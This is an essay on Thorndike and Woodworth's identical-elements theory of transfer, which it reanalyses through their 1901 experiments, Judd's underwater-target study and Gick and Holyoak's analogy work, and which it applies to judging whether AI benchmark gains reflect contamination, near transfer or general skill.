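# Thorndike's identical-elements theory of transfer as a test of AI benchmark gains

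## The question and the terms: transfer, overlap and general skill

Transfer of learning is the effect that training on one task has on performance of another. Psychologists have studied it since the end of the nineteenth century, mostly in schoolchildren and students. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth put forward one of the oldest explanations, the theory of identical elements. They argued, from experiments on estimating areas and marking letters, that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that the two have something in common. People who evaluate artificial intelligence now face much the same problem when, for example, a language model's score on a mathematics test rises by 20 points after further training and they want to know what else it can do better. The model may have become better at reasoning in general, in which case it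 should also improve at physics and programming. It may have become better only at that type of mathematics. Or it may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training, in which case the higher score is little evidence even of better mathematics.

### What a model may have met before the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI models. MATH500, for example, consists of 500 competition math problems. A model's training corpus is all the text and other data used to train it, such as web pages, books and computer code, including many worked exercises. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as solved algebra problems.

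Contamination is the presence of test items, or equivalents of them, in the training corpus. One forum post in which a student copies out a benchmark problem is enough. An exact duplicate repeats a test item word for word, or nearly so, while a semantic duplicate has the same content in different words or form. For example, an invented test item might read, "Maria buys 12 pencils at 30 cents each and pays with a five-dollar note. How much change does she receive?" A web page with that text is an exact duplicate. A semantic duplicate might read, "A gardener with $5.00 takes a dozen seed packets priced at $0.30 apiece. What is left in her purse?" Both problems require the same calculation and have the same answer, $1.40, but the two texts have no two consecutive words in common.

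This is why the usual safeguard, an n-gram filter, fails. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A 13-gram filter, of the kind OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, flags any training text that shares a run of 13 words with a test item. Maria's problem is 20 words long, so it contains eight such runs. The filter catches a copy, which matches on all eight, but misses the gardener problem, which matches on none. Shortening the run helps only to a point, because a phrase like "how much change does she receive" must occur in many exercises that were not copied from the test, and the filter would flag those too.

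In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected semantic duplicates of benchmark items from the public training corpus of the model Olmo 3 and tested how many of them standard filters removed. The 13-gram filter removed 6.09 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.10 percent for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. All the filters together removed 10.87 and 0.57 percent, respectively. In one MBPP pair, the benchmark task is to write a function that flattens a nested list (turns a list of lists into one plain list), and the reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. The training text contains a function that does the same job with different variable names, by calling itself on each inner list.

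Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. This definition is sensible but broad. Flattening a list, for example, is a stock exercise in programming courses, and a model that learned to do it from such a course has learned a real skill. Whether that exercise counts as contamination or ordinary teaching depends partly on how broad a skill the benchmark's designers meant to sample.

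A more direct remedy is to test on held-out items, which are deliberately kept out of training. For example, a developer might fine-tune on the even-numbered half of a benchmark and hold out the odd-numbered half. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a programme, announced in July (NIST, 2026), in which developers submit their models and the institute tests them on data the developers never see. This secrecy keeps copies of the test out of the training data, but it does less against semantic duplicates, because two people can write the same exercise independently, and one of them may have put it on the web years ago.

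NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed items, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. A model that had memorised the benchmark's answers might score 95 percent on the first measure and 60 percent on the second. But generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, and the 20-point rise in mathematics raises a question about dissimilar ones.

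### Measuring transfer

Transfer can be positive, zero or negative. It is positive when someone who can drive one car learns to drive a second one quickly, and negative when a typist who moves to a keyboard with two keys swapped at first does worse on those keys than a beginner. Near transfer is transfer to a task much like the trained one, such as from adding three-digit numbers to adding four-digit numbers. Far transfer is transfer to a task that differs from the trained one in content or context, such as from adding numbers to planning a household budget. Dinsmore et al. (2014) cite a review of educational studies from 2003 to 2009 which found that many did not define transfer.

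A simple measure is the transfer ratio, the gain on an untrained test divided by the gain on the trained material:

transfer ratio = (untrained test after − before) ÷ (trained material after − before)

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's mathematics score from 50 to 70 and its physics score from 40 to 46, but lowers its history score from 65 to 63. The ratio of each subject's change to the mathematics gain is 6/20 = 0.3 for physics and −2/20 = −0.1 for history. People tend to improve on a test just by taking it a second time, so a careful study of human learners first subtracts the gain of a control group that took the test twice without the training.

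In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems only. One version learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. Its average on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 22.1 points, from 27.7 to 49.8, which is close to the case imagined at the start. Its average rose by 15.1 points on four tests of other reasoning, but fell by 24.6 points on four tests that call for little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. If the mathematics benchmarks stand in for the trained material, the transfer ratio is 0.68 for the other reasoning tests and −1.11 for the tests that call for little reasoning, where the model lost more points than it gained in mathematics.

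The average of 0.68 does not show a broad improvement in reasoning, because nearly all of it comes from a single test of planning, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. Scores on graduate-level science questions rose by 13.3 points, but scores fell by 7.8 on programming and by 2.8 on medical questions. The low starting score on the planning test may mean that the model often failed to give its answer in the required form before fine-tuning. If so, part of what transferred was the habit of finishing an answer properly, which is useful but not what people usually mean by reasoning.

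The choice of units also affects the result. Huan and colleagues use a Transferability Index that divides one relative gain by another, counting a rise from 13 to 52 as 300 percent. On that scale, the loss on the non-reasoning tests is −0.41 instead of −1.11. The ratio means little when the gain on the trained material is small. A second version of the model gained only 4.6 points in mathematics and had an index of 741.5 percent for other reasoning.

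### Formal discipline and its rival

If a gain in mathematics does spread, one very old explanation is formal discipline, the doctrine that hard study strengthens general mental faculties as exercise strengthens a muscle. In the nineteenth century it was a standard defence of teaching Latin and geometry in schools. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a chapter on the history of transfer research, quotes Thorndike's 1906 summary of the doctrine: "any gain in any faculty was a gain for the faculty as a whole". On this view, a pupil who reasons his way through Euclid will afterwards reason better about politics.

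Thorndike thought that training on one task obviously spreads to others, and that the open questions were how far it spreads and how. His answer was that a second task improves through what it has in common with the first, and that these common elements determine the amount of improvement. Addition helps with multiplication because multiplication is largely addition, and Latin helps with French because many facts learned for one are useful in the other. An identical element is anything learned in one task that is used unchanged in another. Thorndike included ideas of method and general principles, along with facts and habits.

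That breadth is a weakness. In *Transfer*, a chapter on training for performance, the US National Academies object that it was never clear what defines an element, and that it is circular to observe transfer and then infer which elements must have produced it. Two experiments in the chapter show that we also can't reliably predict transfer from how similar two tasks look. In one, people checked sums such as B + 3 = E, where E is three letters after B. At first they counted, and each extra step added 486 milliseconds. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials each, it added only 45. The experimenters then changed the ten letters but kept the task the same, and the added time per step rose almost to its original level. In the other experiment, speakers of English and German repeated one sentence 12 times, getting faster, and then had to say it in the other language. They were just as fast, although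 every mouth movement was different.

Tasks that look the same may therefore have little in common for the learner, who in the first experiment had probably come to remember individual answers. A filter that compares strings of words can overstate the overlap between such tasks, and it can also miss the overlap between tasks that look different but have nearly everything in common.

### Nine dimensions of distance

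Even when the common elements are hard to see, we can describe precisely how the two tasks differ. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, reviewed a century of argument over whether far transfer occurs. They attributed the lack of progress to researchers comparing "apples and oranges", since each used "far" for a different kind of distance. They proposed describing that distance along nine dimensions, three for the content of what transfers and six for the context. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a pupil who has learned percentages in a mathematics lesson.

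| Dimension | What it records | Towards one end | Towards the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill (content) | How general the skill is | Fixed steps for taking 15 percent off a price | The principle that every percentage is a percentage of something |
| Performance change (content) | Which improvement counts | The pupil works faster | The pupil chooses a better method |
| Memory demands (content) | How much the pupil must supply unprompted | The teacher says to use percentages | The pupil must notice that percentages apply |
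| Knowledge domain (context) | Subject matter | Another arithmetic problem | Dilution in chemistry |
| Physical context | Place | The same classroom | A shop |
| Temporal context | Delay | The same lesson | Two years later |
| Functional context | Purpose | A school exercise | A loan agreement |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Alone both times | Splitting a bill with friends |
| Modality | Form of the task | Written both times | A spoken question |

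Barnett and Ceci expected transfer to be easiest when a learner applies a general principle to a specific task and has to remember little without help, according to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training for older adults.

A test can be near on one dimension and far on another. *If You Learn A, Will You Be Better Able to Learn B?*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, gives the example of pupils who learn to read a map in geography and then struggle with a historical map in a history lesson. If both lessons take place in the same building in the same week, and each pupil works alone on paper for a school mark, five of the six context dimensions are near. Only the knowledge domain differs, but that can be enough to hinder transfer. For this reason Barnett and Ceci called it misguided to estimate one effect size for far transfer, and a single transfer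 ratio, such as the 0.68 above, has the same defect.

Some of the dimensions have no obvious meaning for a language model, but researchers can still build tests at graded distances from the training problems. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from 64 competitive programming problems and wrote or selected further tests that had less and less in common with them. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the 64 problems in two ways. One version learned by imitating reference solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own solutions and is rewarded for those that work. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training each version when it solved about 70 percent of the original problems. The gains below are in percentage points over the model before training, with the transfer ratio in brackets.

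| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The original problems | +43 | +46 |
| Same problems, solved in C++ instead of Python | +20 (0.47) | +38 (0.83) |
| Same underlying task, told as a new story | 0 (0.00) | +14 (0.30) |
| Different problem, same family of algorithms | −6 (−0.14) | +8 (0.17) |
| Recent problem with no intended connection | −2 (−0.05) | +12 (0.26) |

With only 64 problems at each distance, differences of a few points may be noise, but the broad pattern is clear. The imitating model lost its whole gain when the story changed, even though the solution stayed the same. The other version had trained on the same problems and solved about as many of them, but its gain extended to much more distant problems. Overlap between the training material and the test therefore cannot determine the amount of transfer by itself. On Thorndike's theory, transfer depends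 on what the learner took from the material, and two training methods can evidently teach different things from the same problems.

### From pupils to models

Nikolaidis (2018) explicitly compared Thorndike's theory with machine learning in *Training Humans and Machines*. He wrote that testing a trained model is broadly a test of transfer, and that machine-learning researchers describe a test set as representative of the training set in much the same way as psychologists speak of identical elements. He added that human and machine learning have more differences than similarities.

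The parallel is an analogy and could fail, because representativeness is a property of whole collections, while an identical element is something two particular tasks share. A test set can be perfectly representative of the training set without duplicating any item in it. The learners also differ, since no psychologist can list everything a pupil read before the experiment, but a researcher can, at least in principle, search all of a model's training corpus if it is public. Such a search ought to make the theory easier to test on models than on people.

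Anyone who claims transfer has to answer three questions, whether the learner is a person or an AI model. What did the training and the test have in common? Did the researchers specify this overlap in advance, look for it in the training material, or infer it afterwards from the scores? Which other tests also improved, and by how much relative to the original gain?

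## Estimating areas and marking letters: Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, a series of three papers from 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth looked for transfer where it seemed most likely to occur. They paired tasks that most people would call a single skill, such as judging the areas of rectangles and of triangles. If practice on one task did not improve even such a similar one, a general faculty of observation or attention would be hard to defend. They left out less similar pairs, such as noticing words and mental arithmetic, because everyday observation and some preliminary trials had already convinced them that practice in the first does not improve the second.

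### Guessing the areas of paper shapes

The test in the main experiment used about 125 pieces of paper, including 13 rectangles of almost the same proportions, with areas from 20 to 90 square centimetres, and 27 triangles, circles and irregular figures in the same size range. Each person wrote down an estimate of the area of every piece. A card in front of them showed three squares, of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres. They could look at it as often as they liked but could not lay the pieces on it. Nobody told them how close their estimates were.

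Thorndike and Woodworth used practice rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, again with nearly constant proportions, so they differed only in size. The person guessed a rectangle's area, looked at the true figure, recorded the error and took another rectangle from the shuffled pile. After one to two thousand guesses, the person judged the original test pieces a second time, again without feedback.

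Six people took part, and the paper gives only their initials. The table shows their average error, in square centimetres, on the 27 shapes that were not rectangles. The next two columns give the percentage by which the error fell on those shapes and on practice rectangles of similar size. The transfer ratio is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Person | Other shapes, before | Other shapes, after | Fall in error, other shapes | Fall in error, practice rectangles | Transfer ratio |
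|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 15.8 | 11.1 | 30% | 42.5% | 0.71 |
| Be. | 28.0 | 5.2 | 81% | 44% | 1.84 |
| Br. | 22.5 | 18.7 | 17% | 47% | 0.36 |
| J. W. | 12.7 | 21.0 | −65% | about 23% | −2.8 |
| W. | 17.0 | 20.0 | −18% | about 17% | −1.1 |
| E. B. | 10.5 | 7.9 | 25% | 87% | 0.29 |

T.'s error on the other shapes after practice was 0.70 of what it had been, and on the practice rectangles it was 0.575. The falls are therefore 30 and 42.5 percent, and the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.425, or about 0.71. E. B. learned the rectangles best of all, with an average error of only 0.4 at the end, but still missed the other shapes by 7.9 on average, which gives a ratio of 0.29. J. W. became much worse at the other shapes while getting better at the rectangles. (The printed proportion for J. W. is 1.75, but the two printed averages give 1.65, which is the figure behind the table.)

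One person, Be., accounts for the group's whole net gain. The other five people's errors total 78.5 before the practice and 78.7 after it.

These ratios are sensitive to the choice of baseline and units. Thorndike and Woodworth noticed that people improved very quickly over the first twenty or so guesses, but they compared the first hundred guesses with the last hundred, so their baseline already includes a good deal of learning. Before any practice, T.'s average error on the 13 test rectangles was 9.0. Measured from there, T.'s error on rectangles fell by about 77 percent, and the transfer ratio is 0.39 instead of 0.71. Using square centimetres instead of percentages raises the ratio. From the first hundred guesses to the last, T.'s error on practice rectangles fell by only about 1.7, from 4.0 to 2.3, while the error on the other shapes fell by 4.7.

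The 13 test rectangles allow a comparison that does not depend on the baseline. They had the same shape as the practice rectangles and the same sizes as some of them, but five of the six people judged them less accurately in the final test than they had judged such rectangles at the end of practice. E. B.'s error was 4.1 in the test, about ten times the 0.4 reached in practice. During practice, a correction after each guess had kept the person's sense of scale fresh, but the test had no corrections. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that judging with constant correction and judging without it are largely separate abilities. Still, everyone except Be. improved proportionately more on these rectangles than on the other shapes, though T.'s improvements were close, at 33 and 30 percent. Thorndike and Woodworth considered this the most important result of the experiment.

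### The ideas and habits that carried over

Thorndike and Woodworth explained the gains on other shapes by considering what a person could have learned from rectangles that would also help with a triangle. One possibility was an idea, such as what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like, which a practised person can use to judge that a triangle is about as big. Another was a habit of correcting one's own bias. Someone who finds out during practice that they always guess too low can start adding a little to every estimate, whatever the shape. They wrote that this happened with Be., which fits the numbers, since a person who begins with an average error of 28 can improve a lot with a single correction.

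The second paper contains a similar case, although Thorndike and Woodworth did not comment on it. A subject called C. estimated 13 lines between 15 and 24 inches long. Her errors were all underestimates and totalled 31 inches. She then practised with feedback on lines of 6 to 12 inches. When she estimated the long lines again, her errors totalled 9 inches. Learning from the shorter lines that she guessed low may have been enough to produce this improvement.

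The clearest evidence for a shared idea came from a subject called N., who at first knew only that an inch is 2.54 centimetres. Her average error on four shapes of less than 60 square centimetres was 22.7. She then looked for two minutes at sample areas of 1, 10, 50 and 100 square centimetres, and her error on the same four shapes fell to 8.8. Next she went through a set of about 80 rectangles 28 times with feedback, making more than 2,000 guesses, and her error on the four shapes fell only to 6.0. Most of what she needed for those shapes was an idea of how big a square centimetre is, which she had acquired before the practice started. Without the second measurement, all of her improvement would have looked like transfer from the long practice.

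After practice, some people also stopped looking at the squares on the card and relied on sizes they remembered. Thorndike and Woodworth thought the new habit was better, because a person can look straight at a square of 25 square centimetres and still judge an irregular shape of 40 square centimetres to be under 30.

None of this happened reliably. In another experiment in the second paper, W. and T. practised on rectangles of 2 to 12 square inches, and both became much more accurate. On triangles, W.'s average error then rose from 0.11 to 0.26 square inch, while T.'s fell from 0.68 to 0.30. Thorndike and Woodworth took such cases to mean that there is "no inner necessity" for practice to spread to a similar task. It spreads if the person happens to learn something useful for both tasks, which the same training may teach one person but not another.

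That may be right, but the two subjects finished with nearly equal scores, and they differed mainly in that W. began with an unusually good one. He took only one test before the practice, so we can't know whether that score reflected skill or a lucky day. A result on weights has a similar problem. After W. practised on weights of 40 to 120 grams, his total error on a dozen heavier objects, such as books and a shoe, fell by 480 grams. One object accounted for 300 grams of that drop.

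The second paper also includes a rough test of whether improvement shrinks with distance from the practised material. Four people practised on the rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres and then judged seven other kinds of area, some larger, some of different shapes and some both. They generally improved less the further the size was from what they had practised. The exception was the largest areas, irregular shapes of 240 square centimetres and over, where the result was better than this trend would suggest. Thorndike and Woodworth thought the difference was too large to be chance.

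### Neighbouring sizes

Thorndike and Woodworth next asked whether even "judging rectangles of 40 to 50 square centimetres" is one ability. If it is, practice with a rectangle of 41 square centimetres should help just as much with one of 42, and after long practice the errors at the two sizes should be about equal. If a person is much better at one size than the other, the gain can't have transferred fully.

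Thorndike and Woodworth already had the data, because each person had judged every size in the practice series between 10 and 40 times. One person's typical error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 6.2 square centimetres at 41 and 3.1 at 42. Ten guesses at each size is not many, so they calculated how large a gap chance would usually produce and counted a gap as notable if it was more than twice that. This person had 7 notable gaps among 90 pairs of neighbouring sizes, where chance alone would give about 4. The probability of 7 or more by chance was 0.12, which is weak evidence. They repeated the calculation for five other series, and the probability was 0.29 in one, below 0.003 in three, and less than one in a million in the last. They also checked whether people liked some numbers more than others, since someone who often says "64" will often be right about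 64. The sizes that people judged best were not the ones they guessed most often.

The calculation has flaws. With ten guesses at each size, the paper's formula makes the gap between 41 and 42 exactly 2.0 times the chance level, but the printed figure is 2.6. The calculation also treats the 90 pairs as independent, which they are not. For example, 65–66 and 66–67 are both on the list of large gaps, and a single odd result at 66 could have produced both. Such problems seem unlikely to explain away the series in which 31 gaps passed the mark, a result with a probability of less than one in a million.

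Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that judging nearly equal areas can involve largely separate abilities, but their test supports only a weaker claim. Everyone practised on every size, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement at 42 came from guesses at 42 and how much from guesses at 41 and 43. The unequal errors mean that the gains were not completely shared, though a good deal of sharing is still possible. To measure it, Thorndike and Woodworth would have had to leave some sizes out of the practice, as AI developers keep test items out of training data.

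### Marking letters on a page

For the third paper, Thorndike and Woodworth chose a task closer to school work, which teachers often defended as training for the attention. Five people practised marking every word that contained both e and s on printed pages. Before and after this practice, they took tests with other targets. On pages with the same layout as the practice pages, they marked words with i and t, s and p, c and a, or e and r. On pages with a different line length, type size and style of text, they marked words with a and n, l and o, or e and r. They also looked for misspelled words, and for the letter A among 500 capitals in random order.

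Eight other people took three of these tests twice with no practice in between, an early example of a control group, which the area experiments did not have. The untrained people took 5, 9 and 14 percent less time on the second attempt, but the total number of words they overlooked rose from 58 to 78.

People who practised got better at finding words with e and s, but much of that improvement did not carry over to the other tests. Speed carried over more than accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth suggested that people had learned a rhythm of eye movements and stops that suited any page. Accuracy rose most on two of the tests with the familiar layout, each of which included one of the practised letters. The share of target words that people marked rose by 19 percent for s and p and by 13 percent for e and r.

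The pair e and r is especially useful because it appeared on both kinds of page. People became more accurate at it with the familiar layout and slightly less accurate with the unfamiliar one, though they did worse with the other two pairs on the unfamiliar pages. People also improved less when the layout was familiar but neither letter was, as in the tests with i and t and with c and a. This is what one would expect if the letter and the layout each contributed, but the pattern rests on a handful of tests with five people.

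The tests were not equally hard. On the pages with the familiar layout, people marked different pages before and after training, and some pages were harder than others. On the unfamiliar layout, they marked the same pages twice and could have benefited from having seen them. In the trained task, the first practice page had unusually many words with e and s, so Thorndike and Woodworth used the second page as their starting point.

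A more basic difficulty is that people can trade accuracy for speed. In one of the paper's shorter experiments, W. practised marking words containing one pair of letters for 27 minutes and cut the time from 261 to 134 seconds, but the errors rose from 1 to 11. The time for other pairs of letters also fell, from 655 to 482 seconds, and the errors rose from 12 to 28. Something had clearly carried over from the practice, but it may have been a willingness to hurry. Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that they had no way to weigh time saved against accuracy lost, so they could not say which of the tests showed the most improvement.

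The individual records also conflict. After practising marking verbs for 90 minutes, T. made 4 errors when marking other parts of speech, down from 15, at almost the same speed. W. practised for about 250 minutes, and his errors on other parts of speech rose from 15 to 50.

### From "only where" to "in so far as"

Thorndike and Woodworth state the theory in one cautious sentence in their first paper. After reviewing their results, they thought it likely that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned" in both tasks. A common element would then be necessary for transfer but might not be sufficient, and in their second paper they describe people whose new ideas had no effect on slightly different material.

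Thorndike and Woodworth made bolder claims around that sentence. They called the mind "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", and regarded attention and accuracy as names for large collections of separate abilities. They also argued that because small changes in the material reduced the benefit of practice, large enough changes must always eliminate it, and sooner than people had supposed. The experiments support the first step of this argument better than the rest. A benefit that shrinks as the material changes need not disappear, and in the experiment with seven kinds of area, the largest shapes did not fit the trend.

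Thorndike later strengthened the theory. In a 1906 textbook, quoted in *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, he wrote that practice in one ability improves others "in so far as and because they are in part identical with it". According to this wording, the common part both causes transfer and determines how much occurs. The 1901 experiments can hardly test either claim, since Thorndike and Woodworth never measured how much two tasks had in common.

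Thorndike also later distinguished identity of substance from identity of procedure. Two tasks share substance when they use the same material, as geography and history both use maps. They share a procedure when the learner does the same thing in both, even if the material differs. For example, a pupil who has learned to look up French words in a dictionary can do the same with German ones.

Some of the elements in the 1901 papers are on the page, such as a letter or a column width, but others exist only in the learner's mind, such as an idea of how large 49 square centimetres is or the knowledge that one tends to guess low. Comparing a rectangle with a triangle would not reveal these mental elements, so the theory was never only about how similar two tasks look. Later critics therefore described the papers poorly when they condemned the theory as a product of Thorndike's behaviourism, which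 explains learning by links between stimuli and responses, and contrasted it with theories based on understanding. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* also summarises the area experiment as finding no transfer from rectangles to triangles, which is too strong, because four of the six people improved on the other shapes.

The theory's breadth also makes it less opposed to formal discipline than it first appears. *Mental Discipline and Educational Values* (Heck, 1912), a survey of the controversy, quotes a 1908 argument by the psychologist James Angell. Angell suggested that a pupil who keeps working at dull Latin grammar gets used to ignoring boredom and discomfort. Any dull task causes much the same discomfort, so this habit could be useful almost anywhere. Angell claimed only that some elements are common to a great many tasks, not that anything besides common elements spreads.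 If so, hard study could have broad effects without strengthening any general faculty, and the theory of identical elements would be true but would set hardly any limit on how far practice spreads.

### The argument from correlation

Thorndike and Woodworth also had a way to look for transfer without training anyone. If getting better at spelling also makes people better at multiplication, then people who score higher in spelling should tend to score higher in multiplication. A lack of correlation between the scores counts against transfer, but a correlation proves little, because some people may have been born with a talent for both.

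Thorndike and Woodworth cited two unpublished studies. Clark Wissler found no considerable correlation among the tests given to students at Columbia University. Naomi Norsworthy, at Teachers College in New York, found none between accuracy in noticing misspelled words and accuracy in multiplication, and little or none among several tasks that involved marking things on a page.

The asymmetry in this argument is sound and applies equally to correlations among AI benchmarks, where two scores may rise together because the stronger models are better at both. The negative half is less secure than it looks, because correlations can be low for other reasons. A short test on which the same person does well one day and badly the next cannot correlate strongly with anything, even if the underlying abilities are closely related. University students also vary less than people in general, which lowers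 correlations further. And someone who spends more time on spelling has less time for multiplication, which could hide a real benefit. So a correlation near zero counts against transfer only if the tests are reliable and the people vary enough in what they have practised.

Thorndike and Woodworth mentioned another limit of all their experiments. They measured how well a person did on the second task immediately after practising the first, not how quickly the person could then learn it. Practice might leave the initial score on the second task unchanged and still make later learning faster. For example, a pianist who sits down at an organ for the first time may play no better than another beginner, but may need far fewer lessons. A benchmark run before and after fine-tuning would also miss this kind of transfer.

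### What the evidence can bear

No experiment in the three papers had more than six trained subjects, and many had one or two. The most frequent subjects are T. and W., who may well be Thorndike and Woodworth, though the papers do not say so. If they are, much of the data came from people who knew what it was supposed to show, which matters in a task where subjects can choose to be quick or careful. Thorndike and Woodworth did not calculate in detail how reliable their averages were, saying that the labour would be enormous and that they were looking only for general tendencies.

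The small numbers also weaken their main argument against formal discipline. They reasoned that if practice strengthened some general power, the benefit should appear in all the tests and be fairly even, because everyone trained in the same way. The benefit was uneven, so they concluded that there was no such power. But results as erratic as J. W.'s and W.'s would look uneven whether or not the power existed, and they could easily hide a small general benefit. The experiments are still good evidence against a large one, because a thousand corrected guesses about rectangles left the total error of those five people unchanged.

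The evidence that identical elements explain the gains is weaker. Thorndike and Woodworth named the elements after they had seen the results. When words with s and p improved, they pointed to the letter s, and when speed improved everywhere, they pointed to eye movements. If words with i and t had improved most, they could have pointed to the column width. N.'s two minutes with the sample areas come closest to a proper test, because she received one possible element by itself and they measured its effect, but the test involved only one person and four shapes.

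The theory was not entirely new. The American educationist Burke Hinsdale had argued in addresses of 1894 and 1895 that power gained in one activity is fully usable only in the same kind of activity, and that it becomes less usable in other activities the more they differ from the first. Heck sided with the reformers, but after a decade of further studies he still called the experiments "suggestive, though not conclusive". Heck also quotes the classicist Paul Shorey, who wrote in 1910 that no laboratory experiment could come near measuring the total effect of a course of study. Shorey was defending classical teaching, but he had a point, since a few weeks of judging the areas of paper shapes is a poor model of six years of Latin.

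At the end of the third paper, Thorndike and Woodworth asked for experiments "carefully devised, as these rough ones of ours were not", to identify exactly which elements training changes, measure each change and find out which changes improve performance on another task. Such experiments require a list of the elements in both tasks before anyone is tested. That list would be hard to write for judging areas, but later psychologists attempted one for computer text editors.

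## Underwater targets and the radiation problem: when the shared element is a principle

In 1908 the American psychologist Charles Judd offered a rival account of what transfers between tasks. He argued that people carry over generalisations, meaning principles they understand and can apply to cases they have never practised. His evidence was an experiment, carried out with a colleague named Scholckow, in which fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw darts at an underwater target.

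Light refracts, or bends, as it passes from water into air, so a submerged target appears slightly away from its real position, and a boy who aims at what he sees will miss. Judd and Scholckow explained this fully to one group of boys and left the other group to find out by throwing. With the target under 12 inches of water, the groups did about equally well at first. All the boys had to learn how to handle the dart, and "theory proved to be no substitute for practise", as Judd put it. When the depth changed to four inches, the boys without the theory kept making large errors, while the others adjusted very quickly.

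Judd published no scores and left out the number of boys, the details of the apparatus and the wording of the explanation. He relied on teachers' opinions of how bright the boys were to match the groups. Writers on education still quoted the result for decades.

### Ninety boys and an air gun

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried to repeat the experiment in Cincinnati in 1941. Darts tended to bounce off the water, and in a separate trial 34 boys missed a seven-inch target from eight feet with 1,520 of 3,400 throws. With an air gun, boys missed a target half as wide, from nearly twice as far, with 4 of 420 shots. Hendrickson and Schroeder therefore used the gun, which left the boys with little to learn except where to aim.

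They divided 90 eighth-grade boys into three groups of 30, similar in age and intelligence. One group received no explanation. Another read a short account of refraction, with a diagram of a rock in a lake. The third read the same account plus one sentence stating that the deeper the lake is, the farther the real rock will be from its image. Each boy shot at a target under six inches of water until he had hit the centre three times in a row, and then did the same at two inches. The table gives the average number of shots each group needed to reach the first of those three hits.

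| Group | At six inches | At two inches | Fall | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 | 34% |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 | 37% |
| Explanation and sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 | 40% |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded, as Judd had, that knowing the theory helps transfer. Their results support a narrower claim, because the boys with the fullest explanation led the untaught boys by 1.37 shots at six inches and by 1.40 at two, so the change of depth added almost nothing. Judd had reported no lead at first and a large one after the depth changed. The taught boys did improve by a larger percentage, but only because they started from a smaller number of shots and that number fell by about three in both groups. The lead of 1.40 is the only difference between groups that is unlikely to be chance, at 2.3 times its standard error.

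Hendrickson and Schroeder calculated that refraction shifted the target by 3.11 inches at the first depth and 1.04 inches at the second. A boy who kept his old correction after the change would have missed by about two inches, more than if he had ignored refraction. Yet the untaught boys needed a third fewer shots at the new depth. Many boys in all the groups missed for a while and then suddenly found where to aim, saying things like "I see the catch". Some of the untaught boys had probably worked out for themselves a crude version of the principle, that the target is not where it seems to be. But the shallower target may also have been easier to hit, and since no group started at the two-inch depth, we can't tell how much of the improvement was transfer.

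### A principle as an element

In 1927 Judd wrote that no subject guarantees general training through its content, and that the teaching method decides whether pupils learn to generalise. He thought people who regard all training as specific are just as wrong as those who expect Latin to train reasoning.

Thorndike could accept all of Judd's results, because he had already counted general principles among the identical elements. The taught boys had learned one fact about light and used it at both depths. Peter Sandiford, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, made this reply explicitly in 1928. He argued that Judd's generalisations are habits of language that happen to be useful in many situations. His example was a mathematics teacher who trains pupils to ask whether each problem is new and, if so, how to turn it into a familiar one. Pupils can ask that question outside mathematics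 too, so it is a common element like any other.

This reply is reasonable, but like Angell's point about dull Latin grammar, it leaves the theory with hardly any limits, since a principle such as "Check your work before you finish" applies to both algebra and cooking. Thorndike's 1903 definition did not help, because it described identical elements as mental processes that involve the same cell action in the brain, which nobody could observe. He also conceded that it is often impossible to tell which features of two abilities are identical. A more demanding test needs two tasks that clearly share a specific principle and a learner who clearly knows it.

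### The general and the tumour

The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak constructed such a case in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), using a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of it, both with prompting.

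Before they saw this problem, Gick and Holyoak's students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together.

The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the roads to the paths through the body. Gick and Holyoak wrote out the story and the problem as numbered statements and matched them one by one. The match is imperfect because mines would destroy the army in the story, while the rays themselves do the damage in the hospital. The mismatch disappears in a more abstract description, where full force cannot be sent along a single route. Whether two tasks share an element can therefore depend on how abstractly someone describes them.

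When students had the story in front of them and read that it might help, 76 percent proposed the converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8 percent of students who had no story. Gick and Holyoak also wrote a version in which the general splits up his army for an impressive parade. The solution was the same, but the problem had less in common with the doctor's, and the figure was 49 percent. So far, this is what Thorndike would have expected.

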